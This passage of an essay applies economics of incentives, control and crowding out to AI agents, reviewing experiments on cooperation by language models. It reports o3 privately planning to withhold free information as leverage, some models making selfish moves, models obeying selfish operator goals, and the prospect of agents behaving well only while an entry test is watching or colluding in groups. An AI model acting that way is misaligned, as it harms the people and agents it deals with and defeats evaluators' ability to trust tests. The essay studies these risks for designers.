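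Not all of Le Grand's examples pass the test. The premises grants do fairly well because the doctor has to produce an actual building, although the doctor can still choose the improvements that add most to the resale price. Fund-holding is weaker, since the saving that benefits the doctor may come from withholding treatment the patient needed. Matching grants for care could attract families who pay a relative, claim the state's contribution and then take their own money back. These grants would still pass, because the test only requires that the loss on each false claim be small, and the limit on the grant would keep it small.

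Le Grand argues that these policies appeal to knights and knaves alike, but he reports no evidence about the doctors' or relatives' motives before and after, so his examples don't show whether knights stayed knights. The examples also depend on finding one thing that serves both knightly and knavish motives. An AI agent owns no building that could rise in value, so a designer would have to find something that helps both the agent's own task and the other agents.

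### Pawns and queens

In the 1997 article, a pawn is someone who doesn't respond to incentives. In *Motivation, agency and public policy*, Le Grand (2003) separated power from motive. A knight or a knave can be either a pawn or a queen, depending on how far they can choose for themselves. The names come from the weakest and strongest pieces in chess. A patient whom the health service assigns to a hospital is a pawn, and one who can pick the hospital is closer to a queen. Le Grand does not want users to be queens who can claim whatever services they like at public expense.

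Giving users more power also changes how a policy can motivate providers. In the hospital example, managers have to measure each doctor's performance and pay accordingly. If patients can go elsewhere and take the funding with them, even a knavish hospital has a reason to treat them well, and managers no longer have to do all the checking themselves. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could face similar pressure. It may be tempted to tolerate cheats who bring in fees, but it risks losing honest customers if operators can easily move their agents to a rival marketplace.

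Choice also has loopholes, particularly when users cannot judge quality. Leigh (2004), an economist who reviewed the book for an Australian policy magazine, compares two schools. The average test score is 80 percent in both Year 3 and Year 5 at the first school, and rises from 50 percent to 75 percent at the second. Parents who see only the Year 5 results will prefer the first school, though the second is probably teaching better. Leigh therefore wants schools to publish how much their pupils improve. Without that information, a knavish school can do well by attracting children who would have scored highly anywhere.

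Le Grand (2010), in *Knights and knaves return*, later sorted ways of running public services into four models: trust, mistrust, voice and choice. Trust assumes that providers are knights, while mistrust assumes they are knaves who need targets and close monitoring. Under voice, users complain to the provider, and under choice they can leave. The World Bank's *Fear, greed or altruism*, an account of a talk he gave there, records his joke that "they are all bad". Under trust, nobody has to answer for poor results. Targets can work for a while, but they invite gaming, as when teachers prepare pupils for the test and neglect everything else. Voice may favour people who are good at complaining. Choice achieves little in a district with one clinic, or where the government will never let a failing hospital close.

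Reviewers disagreed about what the 2003 book contributed. Leigh agreed that pay systems should work for both knights and knaves, and called this "good, sensible stuff", but he found it less interesting than the question of how much choice users should have. He had doubts about Le Grand's plan to give every 18-year-old £10,000 for education, a house, a business or a pension. He thought the money might lead some young people to work less, and that spending it on houses might push up house prices. Le Grand admitted there was no easy way to stop recipients from turning the grant into cash.

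A sympathetic review from Progressive Britain describes the book's aim as a system that helps staff to become knights and users to become queens. This is more ambitious than robustness, which only requires that a policy work even if nobody's motives improve, and that it not lose the knights who are already there. A designer who tried to create knights and failed would be left with a policy that relies on trusting knaves.

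Le Grand (2011) returns to the danger of losing knights in *Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services*, which discusses competition between schools and between hospitals. Critics feared that competition would make public-spirited staff feel exploited and gradually turn them into knaves. Le Grand replies that this is a question of fact, and that state employees are not always knights anyway. He cites a study of British nursing homes in which commercial and non-profit operators reported similar motives, most often a wish to meet old people's needs and a sense of duty to society.

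That study gives reason not to infer people's motives from the kind of organisation they work for. It is weaker evidence about whether incentives change motives. The operators were describing themselves, and people running a business have reason to sound caring. It also compared two kinds of operator at one time, so it could not show whether either had been more public-spirited before it had to compete. To find out whether knights become knaves, researchers need to compare how similar people behave with and without an incentive.

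## What happens when people are treated as knaves?

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld made this kind of comparison in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In each pair of participants, one played a worker and the other played a principal, the person the worker works for. The worker has 120 points and chooses how many to give up. The principal receives two points for each point the worker gives up, but the worker gets nothing in return, so a knave keeps all 120.

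Before the worker chooses, the principal may impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. A principal who follows Hume's maxim will always impose it, because it costs nothing and a knave will otherwise give nothing. Workers stated what they would give with and without the minimum, so Falk and Kosfeld could see how each of them responded to control.

| Minimum | Average *x* without control | Average *x* with control | Change |
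|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −12.9 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | −1.3 |

On average, principals did better when they chose not to impose a minimum, whichever minimum was available to them. The lowest minimum reduced the average gift the most, by about half, while the highest made little difference.

These averages combine workers who responded in opposite ways. With the minimum of 10, the workers divided as follows. The last row gives the figures needed for the groups to match the overall averages.

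| Response to control | Share of workers | *x* without control | *x* with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave less | 57% | 32.3 | 18.7 |
| Gave more | 25% | 1.9 | 11.1 |
| No change | 18% | about 23 | about 23 |

The workers who gave more had been behaving almost exactly like knaves, and they responded to the rule as Hume would have expected. Each gave 9.2 points more, which raised the average across all workers by 2.3. But each of the workers who gave less cut 13.6 points, which lowered the average by 7.8. Overall, average *x* fell by 5.5 points, and the principal lost 11 points.

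The workers who cut back still gave 18.7 points on average, well above the 10 they had to give, so they did not become knaves. Control in this experiment mostly made generous workers less generous, whereas Le Grand feared that incentives would turn knights into knaves.

### How many knaves would justify the control?

Suppose that nobody is neutral and that a share *s* of workers respond to the minimum of 10 like those who gave more. Control then adds 9.2 × *s* to the average gift and takes away 13.6 × (1 − *s*). The two are equal when

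*s* = 13.6 / (9.2 + 13.6) ≈ 0.60.

Control is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 60 percent of workers are knaves or close to it. Neutral workers lower this threshold, since controlling them brings neither gain nor loss. In the experiment, 18 percent of workers were neutral, so control would have broken even if about 49 percent of all workers had been knaves, but only 25 percent were.

Stronger enforcement changes the result, because a higher minimum gets more from each knave and leaves knights less room to cut back. In the worst case, every knight gives 32.3 points freely but only the minimum *m* under control, and knaves give nothing unless forced. If *s* is the share of knaves, the average gift is 32.3 × (1 − *s*) without control and *m* with it, so control raises the average when *s* is greater than 1 − *m* / 32.3. This threshold is 85 percent for a minimum of 5, 69 percent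 for 10, 38 percent for 20 and 7 percent for 30. A principal who can force workers to give nearly what knights would give freely has little reason to worry about offending knights. A weak rule is much riskier, since it can offend them while getting very little from knaves.

Enforcement was free in the experiment, but it seldom is elsewhere. If checking each worker cost the principal 4 points, the threshold would rise from 60 percent to about 68 percent.

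The experiment also made control easy by reducing the whole job to one number. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, points out that no employer can write an enforceable contract requiring an employee to work hard and well. Most employment contracts are therefore incomplete, meaning that they cannot distinguish all the situations in which different acts would be best. An employer can require eight hours at a desk but depends on the worker's goodwill for much of what happens there, so a high minimum number of hours may not protect the employer if that goodwill is lost.

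### Why control can backfire

Economists had usually assumed that an incentive adds to whatever public spirit people already have. Titmuss disputed this in *The Gift Relationship*, his book on blood donation, and claimed that payment could lead people to adopt a "market mentality". Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, recall that few economists believed him. Economists had little evidence that public spirit affected behaviour much, and even less that incentives weakened it.

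By 2012, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes had reviewed fifty economic experiments, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, and found that crowding out was common. They distinguish four ways it can happen.

People infer the motives of whoever imposes an incentive. A principal who sets a minimum shows that he expects the worker to shirk, or that he wants as much as he can get, and the worker may then be less generous to him. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe how the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days a year in December 2001. Ten times as many firemen called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Anger at being distrusted would explain this, though some firemen may also have come to see the fifteen days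 as an entitlement.

An incentive can also change what kind of situation people think they are in. Bowles recounts the standard example, a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents then came late twice as often, and kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Bowles suggests that parents had felt obliged not to inconvenience the teachers, and that the fine led them to think of lateness as something they could buy. He allows that other explanations are possible. For instance, parents may have been unsure how the centres would treat lateness, and learned from the fine that nothing much would happen to them. They would still have known this after the fine ended.

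Some people dislike losing control over what they do, whatever they think of the person who controls them. In an experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After the experimenters rewarded them with a toy for helping, the children helped 40 percent less often. A toy is hardly a sign of distrust, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think it changed helping from something the children chose to do into something they did for a reward.

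Those three effects depend on the situation, and may end when the incentive does. Over a longer period, incentives might also change which values people acquire. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey raised this objection to Hume in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), arguing that laws written in distrust of citizens weaken the civic virtue that leads people to obey them voluntarily. Citizens do have some of this virtue to lose, since Americans, as Bowles notes, pay far more tax than would maximise their expected income. If Frey is right, following Hume's maxim may create more knaves, whom a designer could then mistake for evidence that the maxim was correct.

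The evidence for this last effect is the thinnest. Bowles cites an experiment in which some participants first played a public goods game with an incentive that greatly raised contributions. When the incentive was removed, they contributed 26 percent less than people who had never had it. The experiment tracked this effect for a few hours at most, and Bowles concedes that experiments this short reveal little about how people acquire values. He also reports that in fifteen small-scale societies in Africa, Asia and Latin America, people who were more involved in markets made more generous offers to anonymous partners. If incentives gradually made people selfish, one might expect the opposite.

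### Small incentives and large ones

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use a short model to show why an incentive's size matters. In simplified form, the strength of a person's motive to contribute is

*s* + *v* × (1 − *c* − *m* × *s*),

where *s* is now the size of the incentive and *v* is the strength of the person's values when there is no incentive. The presence of any incentive at all removes a share *c* of those values, and each unit of incentive removes a further share *m*. With no incentive, the motive is just *v*.

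Suppose *v* is 10, *c* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.02. An incentive of 2 produces a motive of 2 + 10 × 0.56 = 7.6, which is weaker than the motive of 10 without an incentive. An incentive of 5 brings the motive back to 10, and one of 8 raises it to 12.4. A knave has a *v* of zero, so even the smallest incentive strengthens the motive. If *m* × *v* were greater than 1, a larger incentive would weaken the motive further.

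In this model, people with the strongest values lose the most, because *v* multiplies both kinds of loss. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three studies that measured people's values separately and found this pattern.

In the model, an incentive can also crowd out people's values and still succeed in raising their contributions, as one did in an experiment with 192 German students. Without a bonus, a purely selfish student would have contributed 25 units to a public good, and the students contributed 37 on average. When the experimenters offered a high bonus to the largest contributor, the selfish choice rose to 50 and the students' average to 53. The amount students gave beyond the selfish choice fell from 12 units to 3, but the public good received 16 more units per student, so a designer who only wanted contributions would have chosen the bonus.

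### Evidence that incentives work

Later researchers found that control discouraged effort less than Falk and Kosfeld had reported. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) summarises this work. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) found that the drop in effort was not always large enough to cancel the benefit of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) found that fewer workers cut their effort online than in the laboratory. Other experimenters found that workers did more under light or moderate monitoring than under none.

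*Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?* reports a natural field experiment, in which people do ordinary work without knowing that anyone is studying them. It used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for hidden costs of control. The workers returned kindness, as Falk and Kosfeld's had, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

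Titmuss's own example has not held up well either. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards brought in more donors, larger rewards brought in more still, and the share of donors turned away did not rise. The gain was smaller than it looked, because many of the extra donors would otherwise have given at a neighbouring drive that offered no reward, but this is not the problem Titmuss predicted.

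Incentives can even strengthen people's willingness to cooperate. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found this effect, called crowding in, in 31 percent of the fifty studies they reviewed. It sometimes appears in public goods games when players can, at their own expense, fine those who keep their tokens. These fines give cooperative players no reason to feel distrusted, and they show that others care whether people contribute.

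The economist Juan Camilo Cárdenas obtained results of both kinds with villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local forests and similar resources. In a game, each villager decided how much to take from a shared resource. In one study, they took 44 percent less than a selfish player would have. A small fine for taking too much reduced what a selfish player would take, but the villagers also showed more restraint, taking 55 percent less than this lower amount.

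Bowles describes an earlier study in which experimenters set a limit on how much villagers could take from the forest and fined those who exceeded it, but the fine was too low to make obeying profitable. Villagers stayed close to the limit at first, but by the last three rounds they were taking almost as much as a selfish player would. Other groups faced no fine but could talk among themselves between rounds. By the end, they were giving up about five times as much income to protect the forest as the groups under the fine. If the experimenters had stopped after two rounds, the fine would have looked like a success, so short experiments can mislead in either direction.

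None of these experiments shows how common crowding out is in ordinary life. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that researchers mostly study sharing and social dilemmas, where people have some public spirit to lose. We can infer little from those findings about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

### When control covers only part of the job

A field experiment published in 2024 tested control in work that an employer can check only in part. The workers, 693 Americans hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, were not told they were in a study. Each received a dollar for going through 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, saying whether each photograph was readable and, if it was, recording five pieces of information from it.

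Everyone then did a second set of 20 for another dollar. About half worked on the same terms as before, while the rest learned that they would not be paid if they called more than 8 photographs unreadable. Only 2 of the photographs were actually unreadable. The limit was deliberately easy to evade. A lazy worker could call a photograph readable and type in anything. The limit could therefore do little to discipline knaves, so any fall in good work would be a sign that the limit itself had done harm.

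Workers under the limit got 5.5 percent fewer photographs right than they would have without it. They skipped fewer readable photographs, but they made mistakes in 17 percent more of them. An employer who counted only skipped photographs would have thought the limit was working.

The loss came from workers who had been trying. Correct answers fell by 8.7 percent among workers who had spent more than the median time on the first set, and the limit made no clear difference among the rest. Time is an imperfect measure of motivation, since slower workers may not be trying harder. Two other measures, whether workers had reread the instructions and whether they followed lacrosse, showed the same pattern less clearly.

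The loss also depended on the difficulty of the task. Correct answers did not change significantly on the easiest third of the photographs, but they fell by 8.3 percent on the middle third and by 20.5 percent on the hardest third. If the hardest work is also the most valuable, the average loss of 5.5 percent will understate what the employer loses.

All of these workers had done the job without control before it was imposed on them, which makes distrust easy to infer. People who join a firm where the rule already exists may see it as a normal part of the job. The limit was also deliberately poor, so the result is a warning about control that workers can evade, not about rules that reliably catch bad work.

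### Control by a person and by an algorithm

If workers resent control because of what it reveals about the person behind it, they should resent it less when no person chose it. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested this online with 244 workers, each paired with a principal. In each of five rounds, the worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints. Worker and principal each earned 12 points for every correct slider. Under control, the worker earned nothing in a round unless they reached a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders, depending on the group.

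In some pairs, the principal decided each round whether to impose the minimum. In the others, an algorithm decided at random on the principal's behalf, though workers knew only that an algorithm was deciding. Human principals imposed the minimum in 44.5 percent of rounds, and the algorithm in 50.1 percent.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found that workers did better when a human principal controlled them, and that a higher minimum did no harm. Control by the algorithm neither improved nor worsened performance. The researchers had predicted that control would lower performance, and that it would do so more when a person imposed it.

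Human principals who controlled their workers lost some of the workers' trust. In the last part of the experiment, the worker received 100 points and could send any of them to the same principal. The experimenters tripled whatever the worker sent, and the principal could return some or keep it all, so sending points required trust. Workers whom a human principal had controlled were less likely to send anything.

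The difference from Falk and Kosfeld's result may come from how the workers earned their money. Falk and Kosfeld's worker saved a point by withholding one, so resentment and self-interest both favoured giving less. In the slider task, a worker who slowed down out of resentment would lose 12 points for each slider. Workers may have resented control in both experiments but shown it only when doing so didn't reduce their earnings. This is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways, and *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* notes that little is known about control when both sides gain from the same work. The comparison between principals and the algorithm is also harder to interpret because principals chose when to impose the minimum, while the algorithm imposed it at random.

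### What the effect depends on in people

Crowding out can happen only when someone is willing to cooperate beyond their self-interest. Control crowded out nothing among the near-knaves in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, because they were giving almost nothing to begin with. A designer therefore has to know whether an AI agent would cooperate without a rule before asking whether the rule would spoil that cooperation.

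To resent control, a person must also work out what it implies about whoever imposed it, and dislike what it implies. This seems to matter in several experiments that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite. Workers put in more effort when the principal gave up the right to control them than when a neutral third party gave it up for him. Monitoring did not discourage workers who thought it was legitimate, but even weak monitoring reduced effort when worker and principal had social ties. An AI agent might recognise a rule as a sign of distrust and still have no tendency to react to that distrust.

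Framing requires only that someone associate certain cues with certain conduct. Bowles reports, for example, that people share less fairly when the experimenter merely describes a game as an "exchange". A language model could have learned the same association from its training text, without resenting anything. An aversion to losing autonomy requires more, because it presupposes that the actor wants to decide for itself.

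For the effects to last, one episode must also be able to influence the next. The parents in Haifa remembered the fine. An AI agent that starts each task without a record of the last one cannot carry over a grievance, although its developer might train a later model on what it did under the rule.

Even someone with all these traits can do little damage without an opportunity to act on them. The workers on Mechanical Turk had one because nobody was checking what they typed. How much the traits matter will also vary from place to place. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Kranton (2017) observes that societies differ in how they understand offers of money. She adds that most researchers have shown only that incentives led to worse outcomes, so the mechanism behind crowding out remains largely unknown. Finding out whether AI agents respond in the same way will require testing them directly, varying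 who imposes the rule, how the rule describes the situation and how much of the work it leaves unchecked.

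## Are AI agents knights or knaves?

Whether an AI agent is a knight or a knave depends on whom it is dealing with. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent is negotiating with a small supplier's agent, learns that the supplier must raise cash by Friday, and uses this to force the price down. Even if it serves the retailer faithfully, it is a knave to the supplier, and it will be as selfish towards outsiders as the retailer wants it to be.

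An operator may need only a few words to bring this about. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, described altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and had it play two games. GPT-3.5 acted out the descriptions to some extent, particularly in the dictator game, in which a player decides how to split a sum with a partner who has no say. Few operators would tell an agent to be selfish, but an instruction to get the lowest price might have much the same effect.

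Most experiments leave the operator out. They show how models treat strangers when nobody has told them to look after one side.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared them with models that answer directly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Only one group let its members spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. The researchers explained the rules but set no goal.

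Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta that answers directly, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, or 94 percent. People averaged 18.3 in the experiment the researchers adapted. Three other models that answer directly gave about 14 or 15. The reasoning models gave less, with OpenAI's o1-mini contributing 5.4 tokens, o1-preview 9.2, and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6, depending on which of its three reasoning settings was used. Three of these five set-ups chose the group without sanctions more often than not, but o3-mini on its medium setting never chose it.

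When o3-mini reasoned more, it gave more, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. However, the figure for the highest reasoning setting comes from a single run.

Agents can also act generously for selfish reasons. Llama explained that one contribution of 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and, "by extension, my own payoff", but in a group of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 to its owner. Llama added that other members might reward it. A knave that miscalculated its payoff or hoped for a reward would also have contributed.

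*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly by adding it to a single model, GPT-4o. The model could keep 100 points or contribute them all to a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split among four players. It contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 percent when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

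The extra steps may have changed the model's goal as well as how much it thought. In one trial, GPT-4o divided the decision into five steps and made the last one "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies, with 100 trials of each game.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Contributed to the public good, without reasoning | Contributed, with reasoning | Average gift in the dictator game, with reasoning |
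|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 42 of 100 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 | 32 |

Cooperation fell in every row of the table, by 98 trials for Gemini but only 6 for Claude. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the same model played with reasoning switched off and on, while the other pairs may differ in more than reasoning.

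The last column makes it hard to call any of these reasoning models a knave, since a knave gives nothing in the dictator game. Li and Shirado also let o1 give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. It did so in 59 of 100 trials, even though punishing gained it nothing.

No fixed degree of prosociality explains these results either. A player who contributes to this public good loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 between them, so contributing makes sense for a player that values others' points more than a third as much as its own. In the dictator game, the giver loses a point for each point the partner gains, so giving makes sense only for a player that values the partner's points at least as much as its own. Yet DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 points in the dictator game and never contributed to the public good. It may lean towards equal shares, which would fit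 both choices because the dictator's partner starts with nothing, while all four players in the public goods game start with 100. It may also have expected the other three to keep their points.

A model's behavior also depends on the other models in its group. Li and Shirado had two copies of GPT-4o play a ten-round game with two copies of o1. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on and o1 somewhat more, and cooperation settled below 50 percent. The o1 copies earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o behaved like one of Brennan and Buchanan's mild knights, who cooperate only if they expect enough others to do the same.

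### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether models help one another when they give up nothing by doing so. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. Each copy always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could ask one another for pieces and send them free of charge, and senders still had the pieces they sent. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

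A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted on time completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives each model's output as a share of that total. To separate unwillingness from clumsiness, the researchers also ran versions in which software made every request or answered every request for the agents.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
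|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The last three models did well when software answered requests on their behalf, which shows they could ask for information and finish tasks. They did badly when they only had to answer requests and submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld help.

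The evidence of knavish behavior is strongest for o3. In 39 percent of the private notes it wrote before acting, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. The case against o3-mini is weaker, because it answered 95 percent of requests when agents did everything themselves. Its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests for them, but reluctance to share can't easily explain that drop. The automatic requests may have been more than it could handle.

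A knave has no reason to refuse to help when it loses nothing by helping, unless it hopes to get something in exchange. Every agent could have had what it needed just by asking, but o3 bargained as if it were in a market. When the researchers gave senders a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, as one would expect of a knave. But its output also rose by 83 percent when they offered no bonus and explicitly told agents to send whatever others asked for, so part of the problem may have been how o3 interpreted the instruction to cooperate.

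### One model, two reputations

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) argue in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* that models come in two kinds, "adaptive egoists" and "altruistic optimizers". They placed 225 copies of a model in a simulated city of nine districts, each with room for 50. Each resident's satisfaction depends on *d*, the share of places filled in their district. It is 2 × *d* up to half full and 1.5 − *d* beyond that, so residents are happiest in a half-full district and prefer a full one to a nearly empty one.

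This tempts them to make moves that harm the city. Suppose a resident leaves a district of 20 people for one with 29. Its satisfaction rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but the 19 people it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and the 29 it joins lose 0.02 each, for a total loss of 1.34.

Li and colleagues counted a move as egoistic if it lowered the city's total satisfaction without making the mover worse off, and as altruistic if it raised the total without making the mover better off. Of o3-mini's moves, 55 percent were egoistic and none were altruistic, while 54 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were altruistic and none were egoistic. The cities of Gemini and two DeepSeek models reached the highest possible total, while those of o1-mini and o3-mini reached 86 percent of it. The egoists were "adaptive" because some of them became more considerate when they could post on a shared message board, which raised the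 o1-mini city to 93 percent.

Li and colleagues describe the altruism as an inherent trait, but their results don't fit that description well. They class the small model Qwen2.5-7B as an egoist, although it made no egoistic moves before it had the message board. DeepSeek-R1 is one of their altruists, yet it never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues told every agent to consider the city's total satisfaction as well as its own, while Li and Shirado never mentioned the group's welfare. An agent that follows instructions will look like an altruist in the city. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini received it too and still moved selfishly.

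### What do current models do?

Newer reasoning models do cooperate, though how much depends on the partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating and made sure the model never came out ahead. The models decided whether to cooperate based mainly on how the partner played and what the researchers had told them about its reputation.

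The models' cooperation shows that reasoning models don't always free-ride, but a knave could have cooperated too. A knave gains by cooperating with a cooperative partner until the last round, when it can defect without losing any future cooperation. In that round, some models kept cooperating and others regularly defected.

Another experiment from the same month suggests that some apparent generosity is a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and had them contribute to a common pool over ten rounds, with no refunds. The target was 120 units, or an equal share of 20 per player. If the pool fell short, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with a probability the players knew. When that probability was zero, contributing protected nobody, so knights and knaves should both have kept everything.

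Huynh and colleagues tested this with three prompts. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and told players that the group must reach the target. The second used neutral words. The third kept the neutral words and added that the player cared only about its own final cash payoff. The table shows the average payment when there was no risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral prompt | Neutral prompt with selfish goal |
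|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Four of the five models paid even when paying helped nobody. Three of them paid about an equal share at every level of risk. When the researchers asked them separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually work out which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they paid almost the same at low and high risk. Some of the older models that gave generously in public goods games may also have been paying a customary share without weighing who benefited.

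The sentence about cash is the closest thing in these experiments to an instruction from a self-interested operator, and it cut Claude's payment from 18.0 to 0.3. But nobody lost anything, because the money would have been wasted. When the risk was 90 percent, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about 20 units under the selfish goal. A knave might do the same, because if the other five pay 20 each, a player who also pays 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average.

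These results show that a one-sentence goal can change what several current models do, but not that the models would harm strangers for an operator's benefit. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, which hardly affected Grok, and each group contained only copies of the same model.

The 2026 experiments therefore support the older finding that models differ widely, and weaken the claim that reasoning makes them selfish. They also give reason to doubt that high contributions show concern for others.

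### Can games predict how agents will behave?

If experimenters tell a model to maximise its payoff and it does, they learn little about its generosity. This objection doesn't apply to most of the experiments above. Neither Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nor Li and Shirado set a goal, and Yadav and colleagues told the agents to serve the group.

Even if a prompt doesn't state a goal, a model may infer that points are what matter when the prompt describes only points and how to get them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested the effect of wording by recasting their game as a community project. Llama still gave 94 percent of its tokens, but the share of o1-mini's choices that were free-riding (contributing 5 tokens or fewer) fell from 69 to 46 percent. This comes from one run, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the original wording had made o1-mini look more selfish.

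The games also appear in models' training data. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), researchers asked a model how much of $100 it would put into a public pot. The model identified this as a public goods game, though they hadn't named it. It noted that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing, and that real people often contribute out of fairness. A model trained on such accounts could be repeating a textbook whether it contributes or keeps the money. Li and Shirado tried to limit this problem in their repeated game by not telling the models that there would be more than one round.

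This objection applies less to Yadav and colleagues' experiment, because exchanging free information is not a standard textbook dilemma. The experiment also resembles office work more than a public goods game does. But its agents had no customers, no lasting relationships and no operators with money at stake. DeepSeek-R1's record shows that behavior in one game can be a poor predictor of behavior in another, and a real marketplace differs from all of these games.

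Games are better suited to comparisons. If researchers change one sentence of a prompt and a model's payments fall from 18 to almost nothing, the change is very probably the cause. A designer can learn from this that operators' instructions matter, but not how often agents in a marketplace will cheat.

### What may a designer assume?

Whether an agent acts as a knight or a knave depends on its model, prompt and operator, so its type is more like a setting than a fixed trait. Suppose a marketplace admits 100 agents that all run a model with an excellent record in cooperation tests. If the operators of 40 agents add an instruction to consider only the operator's profit, and the model obeys, the marketplace has 40 knaves. The operators could add or remove that instruction at any time, and the designer would not see the change.

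The mixture can also change as operators switch to models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which models would spread if agents copied those that did better. In a population of six that all played together, the model that paid least relative to its partners did best. At a risk of 90 percent, groups then reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if operators had picked models at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, when the risk was moderate or high, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its share. A designer therefore can't assume that competition will always favour knaves or that it will remove them.

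Testing each agent together with its prompt would be more informative than testing the model alone, but an agent may recognise the test. Li and Shirado began every session by telling the model that it was taking part in a study, and a model that can identify an unnamed public goods game might recognise an entry test without being told. If agents must pass the test to enter a marketplace, a knave benefits from acting like a knight until it is admitted. A designer can therefore learn more from an agent that fails than from one that passes.

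## Do AI agents behave worse in groups, as Hume said people do?

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents that behave well in isolation may drift into collusion when they interact, and that audits of single agents will miss it. Hume thought something similar of people. He argued that honour restrains them less when they act as a group, because their own side approves of whatever they do for it, and that a majority decides what the whole group does.

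These reasons have to be adapted for AI agents, which may have no sense of honour and no wish to be liked. The main restraint on an agent is its training, which disposes it to refuse certain acts. A group could weaken that restraint if the agent takes other agents' conduct as a sign that an act is allowed. Other agents can also influence it even if it doesn't want their approval. Their messages reach it as text, just as its operator's instructions do, and a model trained to be helpful may act on a request without much regard for who sent it. The point about majority decisions applies most directly, since a designer can have agents vote or sit on a panel that reviews another agent's work.

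### The Hugging Face incident

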